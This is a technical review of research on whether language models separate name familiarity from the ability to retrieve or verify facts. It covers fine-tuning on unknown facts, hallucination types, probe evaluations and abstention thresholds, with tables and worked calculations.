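To verify a statement that something cures a disease, a model needs information about whether the disease and the cure belong together. Familiarity with the disease's name is not enough, because the name is equally familiar whether the proposed cure is right or wrong.

Familiarity with the proposed answer could still help, since a model could reject a wrong candidate just because it never appeared in the training sentences. Davidson and colleagues partially checked for this by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on such questions stayed close to its level before training, so the models did not start accepting Hoibalbali as a cure for any disease. But they already knew a lot about malaria, which makes this mistake easy to avoid. A harder test would propose the cure for one invented disease as the cure for another, so that both names were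 familiar and only the combination was wrong. In Cao and colleagues' experiment with objects and locations, GPT-4.1 often accepted wrong combinations of this kind.

### Three levels of exposure in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues propose that a fact passes through three regimes as a model's exposure to it grows. At first the model can neither verify nor produce the fact, then it can verify but not produce it, and finally it can do both. They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using three kinds of records from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500, which the media cover heavily; scores of NBA games; and winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage.

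Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. The shift to the third regime came earliest for the stock index, and the lottery numbers never fully reached it. The name "S&P 500" is equally familiar in questions about any date, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain why the models did better on recent dates.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a model can verify correctly by guessing but can hardly guess an exact score. Suppose a model can verify a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest. Whatever its tendency to say yes,

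k = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

For these games, k is 0.80 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.68, so a gap of 18 percentage points remains. But the correction removes nearly all of the average gap across the three kinds of record.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Verifies, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
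| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

The frontier results are therefore weaker evidence for the gap than the experiments with invented facts, where verification rose above chance while generation was still near zero. Even the 18-point gap may arise partly because generating a score requires a more precise memory than verifying one. The wrong basketball scores were off by up to ten points, so a model that remembered a score only roughly could reject some of them without being able to produce the right one.

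Davidson and colleagues also used the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart to test whether old answers persist after an update. They asked models whether a certain song held a certain position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. But a song that was third last week is probably close to third this week, so it is a more plausible mistake. The models also confused the right song with songs from later weeks, which looks more like confusion between similar facts than an outdated fact persisting.

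### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Training a model on new facts can also make it worse at retrieving old ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this using 3,000 invented people. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B four attributes of 2,000 of these people: birth year, death year, major and university. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In four further versions, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute were instead about the remaining 1,000 people, whose attributes the model had not been taught.

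The table gives the model's accuracy on the test group, whose facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

| Attribute fine-tuned on unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Major | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| Major | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% |

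Accuracy fell by half or more for the affected attribute but by no more than about three points for the others. Every column tests the same people, so if the names had simply become less familiar, the loss would have affected all four attributes. The damage must involve the relation, or how the model combines it with the name.

Dang and colleagues traced the problem to attention. They measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began to produce the answer, averaged over layers 12–24 of 28. As the share of unknown people in the fine-tuning questions rose, attention to the name fell along with accuracy. A plausible reason is that an unknown person's name gives the model nothing to retrieve, so fine-tuning teaches it to rely on the rest of the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering towards "unknown" also reduces attention to a name, but in Dang and colleagues'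 study the model attended less even to the names of known people.

The damage also depended more on the wording of the question than on its meaning. In tests with reasoning questions, accuracy fell 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 6.7 points on those with the same meaning but different wording. This is further evidence that fine-tuning changed how the question triggers retrieval.

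To test whether attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the damage on both the affected attribute and a separate set of real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty. Changes in attention therefore seem to matter, but the amount of attention on the name cannot fully explain the damage.

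The order of training also mattered. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model mostly on unknown people and saved the questions about known people, a fifth of the total, until the end. Accuracy and attention to names were both higher than when they mixed the same questions, and accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known people. None of the questions concerned the people in the test group, so the model must have kept the facts about them through the fine-tuning on unknown people rather than relearning them.

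Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest instead that new facts overwrote old ones in the MLP layers of their small model. When they trained it on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and they reproduced the main effects in a simple network with no attention. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped only partly.

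The two studies may describe different kinds of forgetting. Dang and colleagues briefly trained a pretrained model on questions and answers, which could change how it uses a question without erasing much. Zucchet and colleagues trained a much smaller model on new biographies, so it had to store many new facts. A model that fails to give a fact after fine-tuning may therefore have lost the fact or only the ability to retrieve it, and its answers alone do not show which.

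### When answers improve but judgments do not

Training can also change what a model can answer without a matching change in how it judges its own ability to answer. Fu and colleagues trained seven models first on facts and then on yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer a question. The table shows the results before training, after training on the facts, and after both stages.

| Model | Correct answers: before → facts → both | AUROC of the judgment: before → facts → both |
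|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.50 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% → 40% | 0.53 → 0.49 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% → 50% | 0.74 → 0.52 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 → 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% → 71% | 0.76 → 0.77 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% → 76% | 0.67 → 0.63 → 0.74 |

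Of the six models whose judgment got worse after they learned facts, only the 3B model lost more than about 0.04 AUROC. The two smallest models started close to chance, so their judgment could not get much worse. The recovery is more convincing than the decline, because training the judgment raised every model's AUROC above its original value and kept most or all of the gain in correct answers.

A model's judgments of whether it can answer questions can become worse predictors of its accuracy even if they don't change. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.8 to two questions it gets right, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1. If it then learns the answer to the question it scored 0.2 but keeps the same scores, one of the three right answers scores below the only wrong one, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the judgments did change.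 After learning facts, the 3B model denied being able to answer 86% of the questions it got right, up from 68%, and claimed to be able to answer 18% of those it got wrong, up from 8%.

Fine-tuning can worsen the model's judgments even when its answers remain as accurate. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 questions cut accuracy on new questions from 67% to 55%, and the AUROC of the judgment fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Fu and colleagues then tried a gentler method that trains only on corrected answers inserted into the model's own responses. Accuracy on new questions stayed at 68%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.60. Adding training for the judgment raised the AUROC to 0.77.

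Judgment training also has to be repeated as the model learns new facts. When Fu and colleagues taught the same model three batches of facts in turn, the AUROC of a judgment trained only after the first batch fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Retraining the judgment after each batch kept it at 0.80. By the end, the outdated judgment labeled 75% of the questions the model got wrong as answerable, compared with 20% for the retrained one.

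They found a similar decline after editing 200 facts directly into a model's weights, with the AUROC on those facts falling from 0.59 to 0.55. This is much weaker evidence, because the model got only seven of the facts (3.5%) right before the edit, too few for a reliable AUROC.

Training only the judgment improved it in all seven models. The share of correct answers stayed the same or rose by up to three percentage points in six of them, but fell from 20% to 6% in the smallest. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 8.6% of questions correctly after it was trained on the facts and then on the judgment. When Fu and colleagues halved the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, it answered 73.5% correctly. Two Llama 2 models learned facts, but no amount of judgment training in the study raised their AUROC above chance.

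In most of these models, answering and judging can be trained separately. Learning facts does not reliably improve the judgment, and training the judgment can improve it without adding facts. The two functions may still draw on the same information, since judgment training might teach a model to make better use of the stored facts it uses to answer.

Fu and colleagues measured answers and judgments but not familiarity, so their results also leave open what role familiarity plays. A model could learn to judge better whether it can answer a question by relying more on how familiar the name is, since questions about familiar names tend to be easier. Learning new facts would then make those judgments less accurate, because the model could now answer some questions about names that still seemed unfamiliar. Measuring the familiarity signal at the name before and after each kind of training would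 show whether it changes with the answers, with the judgments or with neither.

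## Tests of whether the two signals are distinct

Fu and colleagues trained a model to answer more questions without making it better at judging which ones it could answer. Results like this suggest that a model has more than one relevant signal. But a single signal that grows stronger each time the model encounters a name could also produce many of the differences between recognising a name and answering questions about it.

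The invented figures below show how. The strength of each of four famous names doubles with each step up in model size, and made-up names have a strength of zero. The model recognises a name whose strength is above 1, and answers a question about it correctly if that strength is above 40.

| Model | Strengths of the four famous names | Recognised | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4 | 0 |
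| Medium | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 4 | 1 |
| Large | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 4 | 2 |

In all three models, strength separates famous from made-up names perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, while the number of correct answers rises with model size from none to two. The difference shows up only among the famous names. In the large model, the two correct answers belong to the two names with the highest strength, so an accurate measure of familiarity would also identify the correct answers. The different trends across model sizes are therefore not enough to show that there are two signals.

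### What two signals should be able to do

The most direct test compares two questions about the same name. The name is equally familiar in both, but an answerability signal should be higher for the question the model gets right. One pair of questions is not enough, because some relations are easier than others for every name. The test also needs a second name with the opposite pattern. For example, the model might know one violinist's birthplace but not their teacher, and another violinist's teacher but not their birthplace. This could not happen if a correct answer depended only on whether the name's strength exceeded a fixed threshold for the relation, because the two violinists would require opposite orderings of the birthplace and teacher thresholds.

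Another test compares famous and obscure names for which the model is equally accurate on the same relation. If accuracy depended on the strength of a single signal, that signal would be similarly strong in both groups, so a familiarity measure could not tell them apart. If there are two signals, the groups should still differ in familiarity but not in answerability.

Researchers can also remove popularity statistically. The partial correlation between a signal and correct answers, controlling for popularity, is

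(r_sc − r_sp × r_cp) ÷ √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_cp²))

where s is the signal, c is correctness and p is popularity. Suppose the signal has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and 0.7 with popularity, and popularity has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness. The partial correlation is only 0.14, so the signal adds little to popularity. But if a poor measure of popularity halved both of its correlations, the same formula would give 0.44. A signal can therefore seem to contain more than familiarity just because the researcher measured familiarity badly. Page views are a poor measure in this sense, since they only loosely track how often a name appears in training text.

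A model that stored a separate strength for each pair of name and relation, with familiarity as the total, could pass all of these tests. Ruling it out requires some interventions that change retrieval but not familiarity, and others that change familiarity but not retrieval. The first kind is not enough on its own. In the example, halving every strength in the large model removes one of its two correct answers but leaves all four names recognised. This looks like an intervention on retrieval alone, even though it weakened the strengths behind both signals. Such a model could not produce the opposite result, in which it stops recognising a name but still answers questions about it.

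### Two curves in the Bielik models

Brzezinka's results almost exactly match the pattern in the invented example. The table shows how well the spread of activity across neurons separated famous from fabricated athletes in the four Bielik models, and how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly.

| Model | Famous against fabricated (AUROC) | Fully correct | Key facts correct |
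|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

Each model was asked "Who is this?" five times per athlete, and an athlete counted only if all five answers passed. The "fully correct" column comes from a strict AI judge with no marking guide, which also failed answers that ran into the length limit. The judge for the last column accepted omissions and cut-off answers but not invented major achievements. The two standards give very different counts, but both counts rise steeply with model size. The 7B model is a compressed version of a larger one, so its results may not reflect size alone.

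These curves can both reflect one quantity, although Brzezinka argues otherwise. The invented example shows how this could happen if recognising a famous athlete takes much less strength than describing one correctly. These models also separate famous from fabricated names so easily that the score has no room to rise. Many of the Polish names were less familiar to two Gemma-4 models, and there the average score across the four kinds of name rose from 0.83 in the smaller model to 0.91 in the larger one, while the number of athletes described fully correctly rose from 3 to 7.

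Even so, the 1.5B model shows that recognising a name is not enough to answer correctly, whether or not a separate signal is involved.

### Right and wrong answers about famous names

The better test is whether the same measures can separate right from wrong answers among the famous athletes. Brzezinka ran this test in each model with three standards, requiring at least three, at least four or all five answers to have the key facts right. The table gives the eight comparisons in which both groups had at least eight athletes. The last column shows the probe's score after one random shuffle of the labels.

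| Model | Correct answers required | Athletes wrong / right | Better of IPR and entropy | Probe | Probe, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
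| 7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The results are inconsistent. In the 1.5B model, moving eight athletes from one group to the other lowered the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.58. In three of the eight comparisons, the probe scored lower than it did with shuffled labels. The highest score, 0.93, depends on only nine athletes the model got wrong. A single shuffle understates how high a score chance can produce when the researcher picks the best layer, so the scores of 0.68–0.78 for IPR and entropy could easily be noise.

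This counts only weakly against a single strength, which should have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. All 42 athletes are famous, and if their familiarity varies little, even a strong relationship between familiarity and accuracy would be hard to detect. The question also leaves open which facts to mention, so the model can fail by adding a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Such an error may be a poor indication of how well the model could have answered a more specific question. Brzezinka concludes that the study did not demonstrate a reliable signal of correctness but did not rule one out.

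Brzezinka also tried semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Across all 126 athletes, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models. Its apparent advantage over the familiarity measures is uncertain because 84 of those athletes were obscure or invented.

Suppose the 11B model was right about 19 famous athletes and wrong about the other 23 famous ones and all 84 unfamiliar ones. A score that reflected only fame would rank each right answer above 84 of the 107 wrong ones and tie it with the other 23. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be (84 + 11.5) ÷ 107 = 0.89, slightly higher than semantic entropy's 0.87. The result therefore does not show that semantic entropy detects anything beyond familiarity. Showing that would require testing semantic entropy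 on the famous athletes alone.

### Holding popularity constant

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison by using groups of questions that have the same wording and relation and differ only in the name. In Gemma 2 2B, a reading from sparse autoencoder latents detected the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.98 for capitals, 0.93 for official languages and 1.00 for currencies, while uncertainty in the model's output scored 0.42–0.55. In 30 groups of questions about capitals matched by population, a measure of prominence did no better than chance, but the internal reading scored 0.96.

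This shows that the reading does not simply track population. It may still track familiarity, because population is a crude guide to how often text mentions a place. Monaco has fewer than 40,000 people but appears in print far more often than most towns of that size. Each comparison also keeps the relation fixed, so a signal that responded only to the name could score 0.96.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) applies the statistical test to answers rather than internal signals. It compares three predictors of accuracy: the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the right answer, and how often the two appear together. When each predictor is controlled for the other two, how often they appear together correlates most strongly with accuracy. Exposure to a fact therefore matters beyond exposure to the name. A single strength per name can explain this only if relations differ in difficulty,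 while a separate strength for each pair of name and relation would easily explain it.

### Changing one signal at a time

Yona and colleagues came close to the required intervention when they suppressed the neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. They scaled their recall score using the model's answers when an unseen name replaced Obama's, and the score dropped so far that the model was answering almost as if it had never encountered him. They did not measure familiarity, so we can't tell whether the model still recognised him but could not retrieve the facts, or no longer recognised him.

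Ferrando and colleagues steered the model towards "unknown", which also weakened its attention to the name, but they did not check whether it could still retrieve facts it had known. A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), examines whether Gemma 2 2B itself uses the latents they steered.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) report a different kind of separation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they studied 2,000 facts that the model recalled correctly. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors at the name from a certain layer onwards and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, they could freeze the vectors from around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen without changing the answer.

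They then looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name. They gave the other layers activations from a different name, such as Bill Gates, and kept a layer in the set only if the model needed it to answer "German". Finally, they copied the vectors from these layers into another prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's name. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of facts in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen.

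Hochman and colleagues call this a strong dissociation between identifying an entity and retrieving an attribute. It suggests that the model can retrieve a fact without first forming a representation from which it could write the name. But producing a multi-token name is also a kind of retrieval, and a familiarity signal would not need to contain the name, so the result does not show whether retrieval can succeed without familiarity.

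The same study also shows why interventions can mislead. In 80–83% of cases, the researchers found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could also produce the answer. If suppressing a familiarity signal left the answer unchanged, the model might have switched to these backup layers, and the layers it normally uses could still depend on familiarity. It is unclear whether models ever use the backup layers without an intervention.

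### When retrieval works and the answer is false

Even a perfect signal that retrieval had succeeded would not guarantee a correct answer. To find the associated hallucinations among wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues measured how much blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the name changed the model's predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q ln(q ÷ m)

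Here p is the probability of each possible next token before blocking, q is its probability afterwards, and m is the average of the two. Suppose blocking the name "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, JS is about 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 30% to 25%, JS is about 0.002, which means the model barely used her name.

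Cheang and colleagues classified errors as associated or unassociated, using the average JS of the correct answers as the threshold. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were unassociated. The proportions in Mistral 7B were similar.

The mix depended heavily on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects in Llama 3 8B | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
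|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. Correct answers are more common for famous subjects, but wrong answers about them are also more likely to come from a real association with the subject.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The vectors at the name were about the same length for both, and around 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token vectors was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. A plausible reason for the higher similarity is that when little information from the name reaches the last token, its vector mostly reflects wording that the questions share.

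The next table shows how well five measures separated correct answers from each type of error in Llama 3 8B. The first three are probes.

| Measure | Against unassociated errors | Against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

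Page views alone nearly matched the probes on unassociated errors, so most of what the probes detected there could have been familiarity. On associated errors, page views did no better than guessing, so the subjects of those errors were about as popular as the subjects of correct answers. The right-hand column is therefore a rough test of answerability with popularity held constant. The best probe scored 0.69 there, so it detected a little besides popularity.

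Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that exaggerates the contrast. Associated errors depend heavily on the name by definition, so a detector that measures this dependence was bound to perform poorly on them. The researchers acknowledge this problem for attention. As a partial check, they instead disrupted the vectors at the name and at the last token, and found that associated errors were again as sensitive to the disruption as correct answers.

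Truth is therefore separate from both familiarity and retrieval. When a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, both signals can be high because both processes worked, but the link it retrieved between Obama and Chicago is not about his birthplace. Since most errors in this dataset were unassociated, a detector could miss most of the associated errors and still seem accurate overall.

Two other studies suggest the same. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the entities in the question and answer appeared together. When they appeared together more often, models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts, even when they were wrong. Every detection method got worse, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest group. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that detection scores in 16 models tracked whether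 an answer stayed the same under different prompts more closely than whether it was correct. A strong but false association between entities would lead a model to give the same wrong answer under different prompts.

### Wrong answers despite stored knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one stored. To find such cases, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of general-knowledge questions. It sampled six answers to each question and counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. It left out the 3–5% of questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

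The researchers then asked the known questions again with other prompts. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models got 4–6% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal with its original prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

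Greenland was equally familiar and the model had the fact stored both times, so neither familiarity nor missing knowledge can explain the error. A true answerability signal would have to depend on the whole prompt. The new wording may not have caused all of these errors, because the original prompt contained three example questions with answers and the later ones contained only one.

To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues steered the models from the average activations for wrong answers towards those for right answers. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known TriviaQA questions but only 5–7% on unknown ones, which makes sense because steering cannot supply a fact the model lacks. The result only modestly supports the classification, however, because the researchers built a separate direction for each type of error, and the one for known questions may have partly undone the effect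 of the new prompts.

The models also tended to get different questions wrong. Of the questions that two models both knew but at least one got wrong, only 9–16% were missed by both. Random errors would overlap by about 3–5%, so some questions are harder for every model. But most of the variation must come from the individual model rather than from features of the question, such as how famous its subject is.

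*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction using only rewordings of the question. It calls an error a semantic illusion if another wording produces the right answer, and a confabulation if the error persists in every wording. This is easier to apply than Simhi and colleagues' method, but with enough rewordings, some right answers will be lucky guesses.

Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled facts less well when the question ran in reverse, for example from the Boardwalk club to Oasis instead of the other way round. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in the reverse direction, so they had not simply failed to store the link. Recall may be harder in reverse because the question starts from a different and often less familiar name.

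### Failing to recognise and failing to know

The two signals are easier to separate with images, because a model can store many facts about Mukden Palace and still not recognise a photograph of it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used this gap to sort the errors of four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The test had almost 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals.

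They counted a model as recognising the subject if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same kind. If it recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name included, such as "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A right answer the second time meant the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the image, while a wrong answer suggested it lacked the fact.

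| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only with the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even with the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers were correct. In both sets, the models failed much more often after recognising a name than because they did not recognise it. Brzezinka found a similar result with famous athletes, but in a far smaller sample.

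The middle row is harder to interpret because some of these cases may be failures to recognise the subject without help. A model that says yes to "Is this Tom Cruise?" might not have been able to name him on its own, just as Davidson and colleagues' models could verify a fact before they could produce it.

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each outcome before the model answered, and scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve. Unlike with AUROC, the score for random guessing depends on how common the outcome is, so it has to be reported alongside the probe's score.

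| Prediction | Guessing | Best probe at the image | Best probe on vectors at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the subject | 74.5 | 86.7 | 79.4 |
| Answer is correct, if the model recognises the subject | 29.6 | 36.0 | 62.7 |
| Type of error after recognition | 49.8 | 33.2 | 53.5 |

The image probe was better at predicting recognition, and the prompt probe was much better at predicting a correct answer. If a single strength drove both, the image probe should also have predicted which recognised subjects the model would answer correctly about, but it scored 36.0, barely above the 29.6 for guessing. This is some of the best evidence in this area against a single strength.

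This test has two weaknesses. First, the image vectors probably contain nothing about the question, so they cannot reflect how easy the relation is, and a single signal strength with a different threshold for each relation might produce the same pattern. Second, the recognition failures included images that the researchers had deliberately blurred or otherwise degraded. The image probe identified those images with a score of 97.0, so it may have predicted recognition partly by detecting poor image quality.

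The last row suggests that the models hardly encode whether they lack a fact or merely cannot retrieve it. But the score for guessing looks wrong. The name fixed only about 30% of the errors made after recognition, so guessing should score about 30 if the task was to detect those errors. A score of 53.5 would then indicate a useful signal, and the image probe's 33.2 would be close to chance instead of far below it.

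### Tests still to be run

None of these studies checks internal readings on pairs of names where the model can answer one question only for name A and another only for name B. Tamoyan and colleagues' data may well include such pairs, but they scored their probes on all names together.

No one has run the accuracy-matching test either. It would compare familiarity readings for obscure and famous subjects on which the model is equally accurate. Maekawa and colleagues' obscure subjects with one frequently mentioned relation would suit it.

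Researchers have tried to control for popularity using page views, population or similar proxies. With the OLMo models, they could instead count how often each name appears in the training text and test whether an answerability probe still predicts correct answers after controlling for that count.

The interventions are the largest gap. No experiment has measured both signals while changing each in turn.

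## Which signal abstention should depend on

Whether or not a language model has two separate signals, its developers must decide when it should answer. That depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is more than zero only when

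p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. With c = 0, it should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold, t, in the instructions of every test and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten benchmarks it reviews mark answers only as right or wrong, which is the same as setting c to 0. Developers who aim for high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

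The rule gives clear decisions in the two mixed cases. Here c is 3.

| Question | Chance of being right | Value of answering | Best decision | Decision based on familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, rarely mentioned fact | 0.3 | 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 | Abstain | Answer |
| Obscure name, well-learned fact | 0.9 | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 | Answer | Abstain |

A familiarity gate, which lets the model answer only if the name is familiar, gets both wrong. It loses 1.8 points on the first question and gives up 0.6 points on the second.

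Familiarity can still help to estimate p, but it may be too coarse to act on. In Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 52% of questions about the most popular third of subjects. At c = 3, answering all of them would score an average of 0.52 − 3 × 0.48 = −0.92 points per question. The best policy based only on these popularity groups would therefore be to abstain every time, which would also give up the correct answers. To keep those answers, the policy needs a signal that differs between questions about the same subject.

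### The case for familiarity

The main advantage of a familiarity signal is that it is available before the model begins its answer. A probe at the prompt point requires the model to process the question only once, and a system can use the probe's reading to send the question to a search engine instead of letting the model answer from memory.

Search also changes which mistakes matter. If searching leads to the right answer with probability q and deducts s points, its expected score is q − c(1 − q) − s. With q = 0.95, s = 0.1 and c = 3, searching for the fact about the obscure name scores 0.7, slightly better than the 0.6 expected from answering from memory. The familiarity gate would then be right to search, even though the model had learned the fact. If q were only 0.8, searching would score 0.1, and the same decision would lose half a point.

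Search can't help with a famous name if the gate never sends the question to search. The model then answers from memory, which is worth −1.8 points, when a reliable search was worth 0.7. A familiarity gate combined with good search is therefore fairly safe for obscure names, but its large losses come from famous ones.

Abstention based on name familiarity is also easy to test, because researchers can invent as many unfamiliar names as they need. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' behaviour on concepts that do not exist is a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare real ones. However, invented names cannot test the more harmful case, in which the model has met a name many times but cannot retrieve the requested fact.

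### How the gates compare

Brzezinka compared several gates on 320 Polish entities, 240 of them real and 80 invented, using the largest model from each of four families. One gate was a linear probe at the prompt point, trained to separate other real names from invented ones. Another was semantic entropy over five sampled answers, which is 0 if all five mean the same thing, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ. This gate requires five full answers and a call to an outside model that groups them by meaning.

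To score a gate, Brzezinka ranked the entities from most to least trusted and calculated the model's error rate if it answered only the first, then the first two, and so on. The score is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. Suppose a gate ranks two right answers ahead of two wrong ones. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. The reverse order gives 0.79. A random order gives, on average, the model's overall error rate, here 0.5.

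| Model | Overall error rate | Familiarity probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.600 | 0.712 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Average | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

Semantic entropy's clear average lead over the probe depends on Gemma-4. Without that model, the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy averages 0.817.

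Gemma-4 is also the only one of the four models that ever declined to answer, and the AI judge marked about 88% of its refusals as factually correct. Semantic entropy would rank these refusals as trustworthy because five refusals mean the same thing, and that ranking would mostly match the judge's marks. The probe would rank the same entities last because their names are unfamiliar, which would explain why it did worse on Gemma-4 than a random order. When Brzezinka left out the refusals, Gemma-4 was wrong on about 90% of the remaining entities, and every gate scored between 0.83 and 0.93, close to what a random order would give.

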